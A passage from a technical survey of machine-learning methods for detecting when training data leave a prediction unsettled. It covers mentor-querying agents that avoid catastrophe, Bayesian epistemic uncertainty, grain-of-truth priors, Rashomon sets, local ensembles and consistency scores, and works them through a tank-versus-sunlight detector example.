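The other remedy is to accept that the class is only approximately right. Li and colleagues left this as an open problem, and Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, addressed it by allowing the best hypothesis to have some error. They show that an efficient learner of this kind still gives an efficient reinforcement learner, one that learns from the rewards its actions bring. But they find that learning can become substantially slower, even for simple problems.

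The road example suggests why. Suppose a road's actual cost can differ from the best weighted sum of its features by a misfit of up to 0.1, and the agent has travelled roads with features (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0). Without the misfit, these two observations determine the cost of a road with features (0, 1, 0), which is ten times the difference between them. With the misfit, the difference can be off by 0.2, so the estimate can be off by 2, plus any misfit of the new road itself. The data therefore no longer settle the new road's cost, and travelling the first two roads again does not help, because the misfit does not average out as noise would. A weaker assumption, that the learner gives the truth at least a small share of its prior probability, leads to the Bayesian methods of the next section.

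### Asking a mentor before a fatal mistake

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, relax a different requirement of KWIK, that the learner fails if any answer falls outside the tolerance. In their model, a wrong action has some probability of causing catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. That probability is small if the situation closely resembles one in which a supervisor has already shown the agent what to do.

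At each of T steps, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the supervisor, called the mentor, who demonstrates an action. The payoff μₜ is the probability of getting through step t without catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through all T steps. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's probability of doing so minus its own:

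regret = ∏ μₜ(mentor's action) − ∏ μₜ(agent's action)

The agent never observes these payoffs, since in practice people see whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero as T grows. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step approach zero, which allows any number of disasters as long as they become ever rarer. The result is only as good as the mentor, because an agent can easily match a mentor who is sure to cause a catastrophe.

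Their key assumption is *local generalization*. Write π(x) for the mentor's action on input x. For some constant L, and any two inputs x and x′,

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The left side is the change in safety when the agent, facing x, copies what the mentor did at x′. The right side is L times the distance between the two inputs.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks a question goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1, even when the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them in advance. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into many short sections, each with its own safe action, so asking in one section teaches the agent nothing about the others. The agent never asks in most sections and has to guess there.

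Each wrong guess adds very little risk because the sections are short, but the risk accumulates. With L = 1, a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, a wrong guess adds an average risk of 0.000025. At least 9,000 sections contain no question, and about half the guesses there are wrong. The agent therefore has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of getting through all the steps, while the mentor is certain to do so.

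Restricting the mentor avoids this problem. The agent must know a class of policies (rules that assign an action to each input) that contains the mentor's policy. Either of two further conditions then suffices. The first is that the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The inputs can then arrive in any order. Thresholds do not meet this condition, for the same reason that a KWIK learner fails on them. The second is that the class has a finite VC dimension d and the environment chooses only a probability distribution for each input, which may not make any set of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as a uniform draw would. This prevents an adversary from choosing one exact point.

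The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class and usually draws a policy according to these weights. At random moments it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. It also asks whenever the policy it has drawn proposes an action and no sufficiently similar input is on record for which the mentor chose that action. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how much each mistake can cost. If inputs have n dimensions and D is the largest distance between any two of them, Plaut and colleagues obtain, for two actions,

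regret = O((dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T)

number of questions = O(T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) · log T + Dⁿ))

The regret goes to zero, and the number of questions grows more slowly than T. Achieving both would be impossible without local generalization, even under the VC condition, because the agent might have to match the mentor without a single mistake. Because of this assumption about similarity, the agent does not have to meet the KWIK standard.

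### Mistakes that change what comes next

An agent that avoids catastrophe is not much use if it achieves nothing else. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that collect rewards in a world where actions affect later situations and some actions can never be undone. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot work out which is which on its own, so it needs outside help.

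Some earlier work avoided the difficulty by comparing the agent with a good policy only in the situations the agent had actually reached. By that measure, an agent trapped in the bad state does perfectly, since no action there would help. The 2025 paper instead starts the mentor and the agent from the same place, lets each follow its own path, and compares their total rewards. It proves that the agent's shortfall is at most T + 1 times its regret in an additive version of the catastrophe model, which sums the payoffs instead of multiplying them. If that regret goes to zero, the reward lost per step does too. The result allows infinitely many states, whereas earlier guarantees of this kind with a mentor covered only a finite number, so that the agent could eventually ask about every one.

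Both the lost reward and the number of questions grow in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithmic and other factors. The exponent is below 1, but it is close to 1 when n is large. The table sets every factor other than the power of T to 1, so it shows how the bounds scale and is not a forecast for any real system.

| Dimensions of the input (n) | Share of a million steps with a question, 2024 bound | The same, 2025 bound | Steps until the 2025 bound falls to 1% |
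|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 97% | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

For an agent with a hundred relevant dimensions, the theorem allows it to ask almost all the time for longer than anyone could wait. Plaut and colleagues attribute this to the number of questions needed to cover an n-dimensional space, and partly to the agent starting with no data. They expect that an initial set of recorded examples could improve the bounds considerably. The bounds also describe the worst case, and a real agent that keeps meeting the same few kinds of situation may need far fewer questions. But they do not yet support the claim that a system with rich inputs will soon become self-sufficient.

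The theorems also still assume realizability. The agent no longer needs a correct model of the world, only a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class can be infinite. This is an improvement, although a human doctor's policy may be no easier to write down than a model of the world. The random questions give some protection that KWIK lacks. A detector restricted to "sun" and "tank and sun" would sometimes ask about a cloudy tank even though both rules agreed on it, and its developers could notice that both were wrong. However, the theorems give no guarantee in that case.

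The similarity measure is, I think, the weaker point, and the tank detector shows why.

If distance depends mostly on pixels, a cloudy tank may lie closer to the cloudy forests than to any sunny tank. A policy that classifies by sunlight then outputs "no tank", and the agent finds a nearby picture for which the mentor gave that answer, so it does not ask. Local generalization rules this out by assuming that the two pictures count as far apart if calling the tank a forest is dangerous. But a measure that reliably separates them already gives the tank more weight than the light, and the training labels did not settle which of the two matters.

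Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. A good encoding, they argue, would treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as dissimilar. The agent needs only the distance from the current input to the nearest relevant earlier one, not the encoding itself, and they argue that this distance is easier to obtain than the whole encoding. But they acknowledge that their algorithm needs perfect distances, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and that nobody has built one.

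## Weighing the possible rules by probability

A learner that only keeps or deletes rules treats all the survivors alike, and a single mislabelled picture can delete the correct rule for good. A Bayesian learner gives each rule a probability and adjusts it as labels arrive. The probability of a rule h before any labels is its *prior*, p(h). Once the learner has seen the training data D, Bayes' rule gives the *posterior* probability of h:

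p(h | D) = p(D | h) · p(h) / p(D)

Here p(D | h) is the probability of the observed labels if h is correct. Dividing by p(D), the average of p(D | h) over all the rules, makes the posteriors add up to 1.

Suppose the rules "tank" and "sun" each have a prior probability of one half, and annotators mislabel one picture in ten. Labeled pictures of sunny tanks and cloudy forests leave these probabilities unchanged, because both rules predict their labels equally well. Then someone labels a cloudy tank positive. That label has probability 0.9 under "tank" and 0.1 under "sun", so the posteriors become 0.9 and 0.1. If the label was a mistake, later labels can still raise the probability of "sun" again.

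To classify a new input x, the learner averages the answers of all the rules in proportion to their posteriors:

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, h) · p(h | D)

This average is the *predictive probability* of the label y. In a Bayesian neural network, every possible setting of the network's parameters is a hypothesis, and an integral replaces the sum.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

A predictive probability of one half fits both the blurred photograph, about which every rule is unsure, and the cloudy tank, about which the rules are sure but contradict one another. To separate the two, researchers measure uncertainty by *entropy*:

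H(p) = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y)

For a yes-or-no label, entropy is 1 bit when the odds are even and 0 when the answer is certain. The entropy of the predictive probability is the sum of two terms:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

The expected entropy is the entropy of each rule's prediction, averaged over the posterior. The mutual information is the amount that knowing the label would reveal about which rule is correct. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) treats the mutual information as epistemic and the expected entropy as aleatoric, because fixing a single hypothesis removes the epistemic part.

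If two equally weighted models give "tank" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each model alone has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of mutual information. If both models give 0.5, the total is still 1 bit, but each model alone also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero.

| Probability of "tank" from two equally weighted models | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
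|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (a blurred photograph) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 (a cloudy tank, under "tank" and "sun") | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) gives an equivalent definition that explains why the second term matters to a learner deciding whether to ask for a label. Mutual information is the average distance the posterior would move if the learner saw the label. In the first row, a "tank" label would move the posterior from 50/50 to 90/10, a distance of 0.53 bits, and a "no tank" label would move it equally far the other way. In the second row, both models predicted the label equally well, so the posterior would not move and the learner would gain nothing by asking.

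The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model as well as the picture. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model class and the features available. A photograph too blurred for any rule that uses only pixels might be easy to classify with a rule that also uses a heat sensor. Researchers have also tested whether the split works in practice.

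### Sampling neural networks

The exact posterior can be computed only for the simplest networks. Most practical methods therefore generate at most a few dozen networks and use their answers to approximate the full average.

*Monte Carlo dropout* adapts a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. The method continues to switch off random units after training and runs the same picture through the network repeatedly. Each pass uses a different subset of the units, so the sample consists of variants of one trained network.

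A *deep ensemble* trains several networks from different random starting values. The networks can learn quite different solutions, but the ensemble weights them equally, regardless of their posterior probabilities.

The *Laplace approximation* starts from one trained network and measures how sharply its fit to the data worsens as its parameters change. It then draws new parameters from a bell-shaped distribution around the trained ones that is wide in directions where the fit hardly changes. The method needs no retraining, though *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) notes that the matrix of curvatures is hard to compute. Many users apply it only to the last layer.

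For example, *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which identifies molecules from mass spectra, uses an ensemble of five separately trained networks, 50 passes with a dropout rate of 0.3, and 50 Laplace draws of the last layer.

In 2016 Taylor and colleagues described dropout as recent progress in reducing neural networks' overconfidence. Deep ensembles followed in 2017. According to *VOLTA* (2026), deep ensembles were at least as well calibrated as approximate Bayesian networks in the original experiments, and did much better than dropout on inputs unlike the training data.

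Gillis and Trappenberg still rate deep ensembles as the gold standard. They attribute the advantage to the members reaching separate solutions, which sampling around one network cannot do. They also report that some methods that need less computation, which measure an input's distance from the training data in a single pass, detect unfamiliar inputs as well as the best methods do. However, an ensemble may still approximate the posterior poorly, even if it is the best practical method. They cite a 2021 study that used computationally intensive simulations to obtain a reference posterior and found that approximations needing little computation often differed from it substantially.

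Other recent comparisons are less favourable to ensembles. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained networks to predict how a car's bumper beam behaves in a crash. A ten-member ensemble made the more accurate predictions, but its error ranges contained the true value less than half as often as they should have. A dropout network that learned its own dropout rates gave ranges that contained all the true values and took a tenth of the computation to train. The task, however, was to predict quantities rather than classes, for one component with two design variables, and the paper suggests that more varied shapes might make the ensemble's members differ more. The results are therefore weak evidence for preferring dropout in general, though they are a good reason to check an ensemble before relying on it.

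In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), deep ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation were all tested, and none of the three came first on all ten datasets. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) found that no Bayesian or ensemble method did poorly on a simple dataset, so easy tests may not show which is best. Ensembles look like a sensible default, but their ranking depends on the task. Any of these methods can miss an ambiguity if every network it samples has learned the same shortcut.

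### When the prior hides the right rule

The main objection to the Bayesian approach applies even to the exact posterior, so better sampling would not remove it. Suppose the posterior gives "sun" a probability of 99% and "tank" 1%. For a picture of a tank on a cloudy day, the predicted probability of "no tank" is then 99%. The total entropy is only 0.08 bits, all of it mutual information. The simple test for disagreement among surviving rules would have flagged the picture, but a five-member ensemble drawn faithfully from this posterior would include "tank" only about one time in twenty.

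More training pictures of sunny tanks and cloudy forests do not help to decide between the "tank" and "sun" rules. Both rules predict the labels of these pictures equally well, so their relative probabilities remain the same as in the prior, even after a million pictures.

These odds can come from an ordinary prior, such as one that halves a rule's probability for each extra bit in its description. Under that prior, a rule seven bits longer than another starts with 1/128 of the other's probability, and a realistic description of a tank might be thousands of bits longer than a description of brightness. This is how the simplest concept can end up with most of the probability, which is the concern raised on Arbital.

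Removing the preference for simplicity does not help, because a prior that gives every possible labelling the same probability also makes every label equally probable for each unseen input. *The Universality Lens* (2025) argues that a large weight on simple hypotheses helps explain why networks with far more parameters than they need can still generalise well. In *Gruesome predictions* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth discusses the same difficulty in its classic form, predicting the colour of the next emerald. Neth points out that a Bayesian has to start from some prior, and that the natural choices all run into problems.

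The mistake takes few labels to correct. If annotators mislabel one picture in a hundred, a single positive label for a picture of a tank on a cloudy day moves the odds from 99:1 to even. But the entropy for that picture is low, so a learner that requests labels only when entropy is high will not request this one.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian classifier could detect the ambiguity if it had the right variables, such as a variable L for how much light matters to the classification. If the classifier is uncertain about L, it is automatically uncertain about pictures whose label depends on L. If light and the tank are equally likely to decide the label, then for a picture of a tank on a cloudy day, the mutual information between the label and L would be one bit.

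Taylor and colleagues add that finding the right variables and tracking their probabilities efficiently is quite difficult in practice. A designer who thought to include L could also have thought to photograph tanks on a cloudy day, so the proposal helps most if the system can discover such variables itself. They list better ways of inferring these variables, and more realistic priors, as future work.

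### A prior with a grain of truth

In her talk for MIRI, Taylor assumes that the prior is wrong and asks how wrong it can safely be. The system has a prior Q over rules f that map inputs to labels, but the correct rule comes from an unknown "true" prior P. On average over P, the system should classify almost as well as if it had known P from the start.

Without some link between the two priors, the system could do arbitrarily badly. Taylor therefore assumes that Q contains a *grain of truth*:

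Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k for every rule f

If k is 100, a rule with probability 50% under P must have probability at least 0.5% under Q. Equivalently, Q is a mixture of P, with weight 1/k, and some other distribution, with the remaining weight. The system is not told which part of the mixture is P. In the tank example, a true prior that puts all its probability on "tank" satisfies the inequality with k = 100.

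This assumption limits the system's total loss. The *log loss* of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer, and the inequality implies that the system's total log loss exceeds that of P by at most log₂ k bits. For k = 100, that is 6.6 bits. However, the system incurs all of this excess on the first cloudy tank, because it gave the correct answer a probability of 1%, so the bound offers little protection if the first serious mistake is fatal.

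The inequality can also help decide when to ask. Before any labels arrive, an event can be at most k times as probable under P as under Q. If k is 100, the system can keep the risk of a serious mistake below 0.1% under P by asking whenever the risk under Q exceeds 0.001%. It would then ask about the cloudy tank, but also about many inputs on which only very improbable rules give a different answer. The designer must also choose k. If "tank" is a thousand bits longer than "sun", k has to be around 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which makes the threshold too small to be useful.

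Taylor said that the research was unfinished, and she did not present a theorem. She said initial results suggested that a system could do well while avoiding catastrophic behaviour in at least some cases, such as online supervised learning. The written talk refers to a note on one of her ideas, *Online Learning 1*, which contains a bound. The learner in the note combines several experts, each of which proposes corrections to the learner's predictions, and the bound limits how much worse the learner does than if it had followed any one expert. The note does not derive a guarantee against catastrophe from the grain-of-truth inequality, and the required calculation may be very slow.

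*A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* deals more directly with a good rule among bad ones. It assumes a known list of predictors, one of which is good. The system follows the KWIK rule, asking a person when the predictors that have scored well so far disagree significantly. A low prior does not exclude the good predictor from this comparison. The system asks only about questions that come up naturally, so that a malicious predictor cannot steer a person towards a harmful one. The note does not prove the hoped-for result that the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of predictors.

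Cohen (2021) later proved a guarantee for a Bayesian system that imitates a human demonstrator. The imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and asks the demonstrator with the probability left over. Its chance of asking then depends on how much its leading models disagree, if it assigns each answer the lowest probability that any of them gives. For example, when there are two possible answers and one model gives "tank" a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.1, each answer is assigned 0.1 and the imitator asks with probability 0.8. If both models give "tank" 0.5, no probability is left over and the imitator doesn't ask.

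Cohen shows that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, there is also an upper bound on its probability under the imitator. The result covers environments that never reset, where a mistake may be permanent. The imitator's questions to the demonstrator also quickly become rarer. The method would still miss the ambiguity in a photo of a tank on a cloudy day if the rule "tank", with a probability of 1%, were not among the leading models.

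### Predicting answers without listing rules

Taylor and colleagues also propose dropping explicit hypotheses. The system would instead hold a *joint distribution* over the answers to all possible queries, which assigns a probability to every combination of answers. If it gives probability one half to "cloudy tank positive, sunny forest negative" and one half to the reverse, learning either answer settles the other. The distribution captures the ambiguity between "tank" and "sun" without explicitly representing either rule.

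Such a system could recognise a useful question by how much its answer would change other predictions. But a full joint distribution over only 30 yes-or-no questions has more than a billion entries, so any real system would have to approximate it. Taylor and colleagues say only that useful guarantees "may be possible" if the distribution contains a grain of truth.

Christiano's 2016 Arbital article *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* describes a predictor that answers 100,000 questions a day, of which a person has time to check one. A day is bad if any answer is unacceptable. Christiano assumes that the predictor's total log loss is at most 10 bits worse than that of some good-enough predictor, and that every bad day adds at least 1 bit to that excess. A randomly chosen question accounts, on average, for only 1/100,000 of the day's excess loss, so random checking allows up to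 a million bad days.

If the predictor keeps an explicit list of hypotheses, and the good-enough ones hold at least a thousandth of the total weight, the person can check the question on which the hypotheses disagree most each day. This lowers the limit to about 1,000 bad days, and Christiano doubts that any strategy can do better in the worst case. Without such a list, nobody can easily tell whether a poor prediction comes from a gap in what the predictor has learned or from a question that is hard even for the good-enough predictor. Christiano left this version unsolved and said it might be impossible, even if the questions come from the same source every day.

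## Comparing trained models that perform equally well

Christiano's method for the easier case needs an explicit list of hypotheses, and a developer can produce a rough one by training the same kind of model many times. Suppose a university trains ten models to predict admissions decisions, and all ten do equally well on past applications outside their training data. Their predictions match for most applicants, but for one, five models predict "accept" and five predict "reject". The university has no reason to prefer either group, so the outcome depends on which model it happened to install. Many researchers treat such disagreement as the practical sign that the data do not settle a case. Finding it requires neither a prior nor the assumption that one of the models is right.

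### Counting the conflicts

The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to such ties in 2001 and named the effect after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. The *Rashomon set* contains the models in a class whose error is within a small tolerance ε of the best:

R(ε) = {f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}

Here L(f) is the error of model f, and L* is the lowest error in the class. Some researchers use the error of a chosen reference model instead of L*. The Rashomon set is the version space if ε is zero, the error is the share of training labels that a model gets wrong, and the best model gets none wrong. Usually, researchers measure the error on held-out data and set ε to a few percentage points at most. Nobody can list every neural network that meets this condition, so in practice the set consists of the models that somebody has trained and that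 meet it.

*Predictive multiplicity* means conflicting predictions for the same input from models of nearly equal accuracy. Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two ways to measure it. Let f₀ be the model in use:

ambiguity = share of inputs whose label at least one model in R(ε) changes

discrepancy = largest share of inputs whose label any single model in R(ε) changes

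Suppose f₀ has ten equally good rivals, and each disagrees with it about a different 1% of applicants. The discrepancy is 1%, because replacing f₀ with any one rival would change 1% of the decisions. The ambiguity is 10%, because some rival would reverse the decision for 10% of applicants. In terms of active learning theory, ambiguity is the probability of the Rashomon set's region of disagreement, and discrepancy is the distance from f₀ to the furthest model in the set.

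Also in 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called the wider problem *underspecification*. They argued that a training procedure can return many models that have the same held-out score but behave differently once people use them.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, measured how much disagreement comes from the randomness of training alone. They trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets. Within a pool, they varied either the starting weights, the order of the training examples or which units dropout randomly switched off during training. In a further pool, they varied all three.

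On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the networks averaged about 86% accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. Yet ambiguity reached about 50%. On pictures of clothing, accuracy was about 93% and ambiguity was usually below 20%.

Two networks that each misclassify 14% of the photographs can disagree about at most 28% of them, because at least one network must be wrong wherever they disagree. The 50% figure for ambiguity can be higher because it includes every photograph that even one network in the pool classifies differently. Adding networks can raise the figure but never lower it. Apicella and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of pairs of networks that disagree about each input. On several datasets the disagreement was concentrated in a small group of inputs, but it was more widespread on both image collections.

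The source of randomness mattered most on the three tabular datasets. Networks with different starting weights varied more in accuracy than networks that differed only in example order or dropout. Fewer of them fell within a given tolerance of the best, so their Rashomon sets were smaller, but the members disagreed more often. The number of equally good models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree, and a developer who always starts from the same weights will probably flag too few cases. The differences were smaller for images, but this could be due to the image networks' different architecture rather than the type of data.

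Two networks can also give an input the same label by relying on different features. For pairs of networks that gave the same label, Apicella and colleagues compared the features that seemed to contribute most to each network's output. On the tables of numbers, these features generally overlapped least between networks with different starting weights. Such a comparison might distinguish a detector that relies on the tank from one that relies on the sun before either is tested on a photo of a tank on a cloudy day. But the methods for estimating which features matter often give conflicting results, even for a single network.

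### Estimating the spread from one trained model

Training a hundred networks takes a lot of computation. *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) describes a way to estimate, from a single trained model, how much the predictions of equally good models would vary. The method considers small changes to the model's parameters that barely affect the training loss, the measure of error that training minimises, and calculates how much those changes would alter the prediction for a new input.

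For example, a tank detector could output at + bs, where t is 1 if the picture shows a tank and 0 if not, and s is 1 if it shows sun and 0 if not. Its training data contain only sunny tanks, labelled 1, and cloudy forests, labelled 0. The detector outputs a + b for sunny tanks and 0 for cloudy forests, so raising a and lowering b by the same amount changes neither these outputs nor the training loss. It does change the output for cloudy tanks, which is a, and for sunny forests, which is b.

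For a large network, the calculation uses the *Hessian*, H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Near a minimum, changing the parameters by a small vector Δ raises the loss by about

½ ΔᵀHΔ

Each eigenvector of H is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. A step of length r in a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λr², so the loss is almost flat in directions with eigenvalues near zero. Let the columns of a matrix U be these flat directions, with length 1 and perpendicular to one another.

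Now let g(x) be the gradient of the prediction for input x, which lists how fast the prediction changes as each parameter changes. A small change Δ shifts the prediction by about g(x)ᵀΔ. If Δ is a random step within the flat directions, with mean zero and the same variance v in each, the variance of the shift is

Var(g(x)ᵀΔ) = v · g(x)ᵀUUᵀg(x) = v · ‖Uᵀg(x)‖²

The local-ensemble score is the length of the flat part of the gradient:

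E(x) = ‖Uᵀg(x)‖

The standard deviation of the shift is √v times this score, so the score is proportional to the spread of predictions among nearby models that fit the training data about equally well.

In the simple detector, the gradient is (t, s) and the flat direction is (1, −1)/√2. The score is 0 for sunny tanks and cloudy forests, and about 0.71 for cloudy tanks and sunny forests. These scores stay the same even if training has put all the weight on the sun. A single detector that has learned the wrong rule is therefore enough to reveal the ambiguity, whereas an ensemble of identical "sun" detectors would miss it because they would all give the same output.

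The flat directions of a real network are harder to find because its Hessian, H, is so large. One network that Madras and colleagues tested had 1.37 million parameters, so H would have about 1.9 trillion entries. They therefore find the m steepest directions and subtract the gradient's components along them, which leaves the flat part. The *Lanczos iteration* finds the steepest directions by starting with a random vector, multiplying it repeatedly by H and making each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. Multiplying by H stretches a vector most along the directions with the largest eigenvalues, so these soon dominate. Standard methods can multiply a vector by H without writing out the matrix.

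The program does this once and reuses the directions for every new input, but it has to store them. For that network, 3,000 directions take up about 4 billion numbers. If m is too small, the score includes directions that the data settle, and if m is too large, the score misses some of the unsettled directions.

The Laplace approximation uses the same matrix but divides each direction's contribution by its eigenvalue, so it becomes unreliable as eigenvalues approach zero. Madras and colleagues skip the division and keep only the directions with small eigenvalues, because the data do not settle those directions.

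To check the score against real ensembles, they trained 20 networks on each of four small datasets, changing only the random seed. They averaged the score for each test input over the 20 networks and compared this average with the standard deviation of the 20 predictions. The correlation was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both Boston house prices and abalone, and 0.50 for diabetes. At 0.50, the score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the standard deviation. The averaging may also make the method look more accurate than it would be in use, since it is meant to need only one network.

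In another test on the same datasets, Madras and colleagues added features that were weighted averages of two existing ones, then broke that relationship in some of the test data. The score detected the altered inputs better than three measures of distance from known examples. This test resembles the case of the simple detector, where two features always occur together in training.

They then recreated the tank problem with photographs of celebrities. In one version, they trained the network to recognise men using only photographs of men with glasses and women without them. It misclassified 3% of new photographs of these two kinds but 98% of photographs of men without glasses and women with them, evidently because it had learned to detect glasses.

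The score should be higher for photographs that break the pattern than for those that fit it. When the researchers compared one of each, the photograph that broke the pattern scored higher only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A variant of the score that uses the gradient of the loss raised this figure to 77%, but the network's lack of confidence alone gave 74%. In two further versions of the experiment, where the network had to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive, no method exceeded 58%.

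These results are poor on the problem that matters most here, probably because a small adjustment cannot turn a network that has learned to detect glasses into one that detects men. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot fully replace an ensemble of separately trained networks, which can reach solutions that are far apart.

### Checking whether agreement extends to nearby inputs

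Models can agree on one input and disagree on another that is almost identical. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (Singh, Keane and Pakrashi, 2026) illustrates this with three university applicants and ten models. All ten models predict "accept" for Alice, and would still do so if her grade average were 0.01 higher or lower. For Mike, five predict "accept" and five predict "reject", and a small change in his grades would make no difference. Mary has the same record as Mike except for a grade average 0.01 higher, and all ten models predict "accept" for her. (This contradicts the claim about Mike, because raising his grade average by 0.01 would give him Mary's record.) A count of votes gives Mary and Alice the same perfect score, even though lowering Mary's grade average by 0.01 would split the models.

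RAD builds a table for each new input, with 25 columns and 100 rows. Each column represents a decision tree (a model that classifies by a series of simple tests) trained on a different random sample of the training data. Each row represents a point, either the input itself or an artificial neighbour. RAD creates each neighbour by moving a random fraction of the way from the input towards one of the ten closest training examples. Each cell holds the label that one tree gives to one point, so checking a single input takes 2,500 predictions.

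Two scores summarise the table. *Model-space consistency* measures how often two models give the same point the same label. *Feature-space consistency* measures how often one model gives two points the same label. Both adjust for agreement that would arise by chance:

score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two labels, the chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of cells that contain "accept". A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

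For Mike, q is 0.5, so the chance agreement is also 0.5. Of the 45 pairs of models, 20 agree (0.44), so his model-space consistency is (0.44 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.11. Each model gives all his neighbours the same label, so his feature-space consistency is 1.

Singh and colleagues divide each score at 0.5, which gives four quadrants. The table shows the result of their formula for one applicant in each quadrant, with ten models and 100 points, and their interpretation.

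| Applicant | Model-space consistency | Feature-space consistency | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 | The prediction is stable |
| Mike | −0.11 | 1 | The models place the boundary differently, and more labels in the area would help |
| An applicant on a boundary that all the models share | 1 | −0.01 | The case is borderline, and better features may help if anything does |
| An applicant whose cells look like coin tosses | About 0 | About 0 | The system should abstain, and someone should check the labels and class definitions |

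Mary's scores depend on her neighbours. If half of them get the same predictions as Mary and half get the same predictions as Mike, then q is 0.75 and the two scores are 0.56 and 0.60. Both are above 0.5, so the method would classify Mary's prediction as stable, although it is meant to detect cases like hers. With a threshold of 0.7, which Singh and colleagues mention as a stricter option, the method would not classify her prediction as stable.

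They also tested whether the scores help a classifier decide when to abstain. They withheld answers from the most ambiguous test inputs first, measured a decision tree's accuracy on the rest, and averaged the accuracy over all answer rates. On a dataset about the risk of heart failure, RAD averaged 0.90, compared with 0.81 for a simpler method that only measured the models' agreement about the input itself and 0.84 for abstaining at random. But the simpler method did better than RAD on wine quality (0.78 compared with 0.71) and on images of handwritten digits (0.97 compared with 0.91). Across 17 real datasets, RAD did better than the simpler method on 11 and worse on 6, a difference that was not statistically significant. RAD did significantly better than abstaining at random.

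The neighbours therefore seem more useful for diagnosing a problem than for deciding when to abstain. In the heart-failure data, every ambiguous patient lay near a boundary the models shared, so retraining would probably not help and a clinician should review the case. In the wine data, the unstable predictions involved the middle scores of 5, 6 and 7, which people may not apply consistently. Singh and colleagues state that accuracy averaged 0.91 for stable predictions and was close to chance in the other three quadrants, but they give no breakdown by dataset to support this.

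Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, combine agreement between models and stability among neighbours in a single number, using predicted probabilities instead of labels:

c(x) = |f̄(x) − ½| − average of |fₖ(x) − fₖ(v)|

Here f̄(x) is the average probability that the models give to the positive label. The first term, called the margin, is the distance between this average and the decision threshold. The second is the average change in a single model's probability between x and random points v a small distance away. If four models give a probability of 0.9 and a fifth gives 0.1, the average is 0.74, and the margin is 0.24 for a threshold of 0.5. If their probabilities change by an average of 0.05 at nearby points, the score is 0.19. The system sends an input to a person when the score falls below a chosen cut-off.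 Two models that give 0.9 and 0.1 have a margin of zero, and so do two that both give 0.5, so the score flags both the cloudy tank and the blurred photograph but does not distinguish between them.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that an input with a high score under the whole Rashomon set will usually get a high score from a small ensemble. Suppose that every model's probability for the input is within 0.1 of the average, and that no model's probability changes by more than 0.1 nearby. With 40 models and 40 nearby points, their bound guarantees at least a 96% chance that the ensemble's score is no more than 0.1 below the cut-off that the whole set meets. With ten of each, the bound guarantees nothing, though they describe it as conservative. These assumptions exclude inputs on which the models strongly conflict. The result also shows only that the ensemble is likely to agree with the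 whole set, and the whole set may be wrong.

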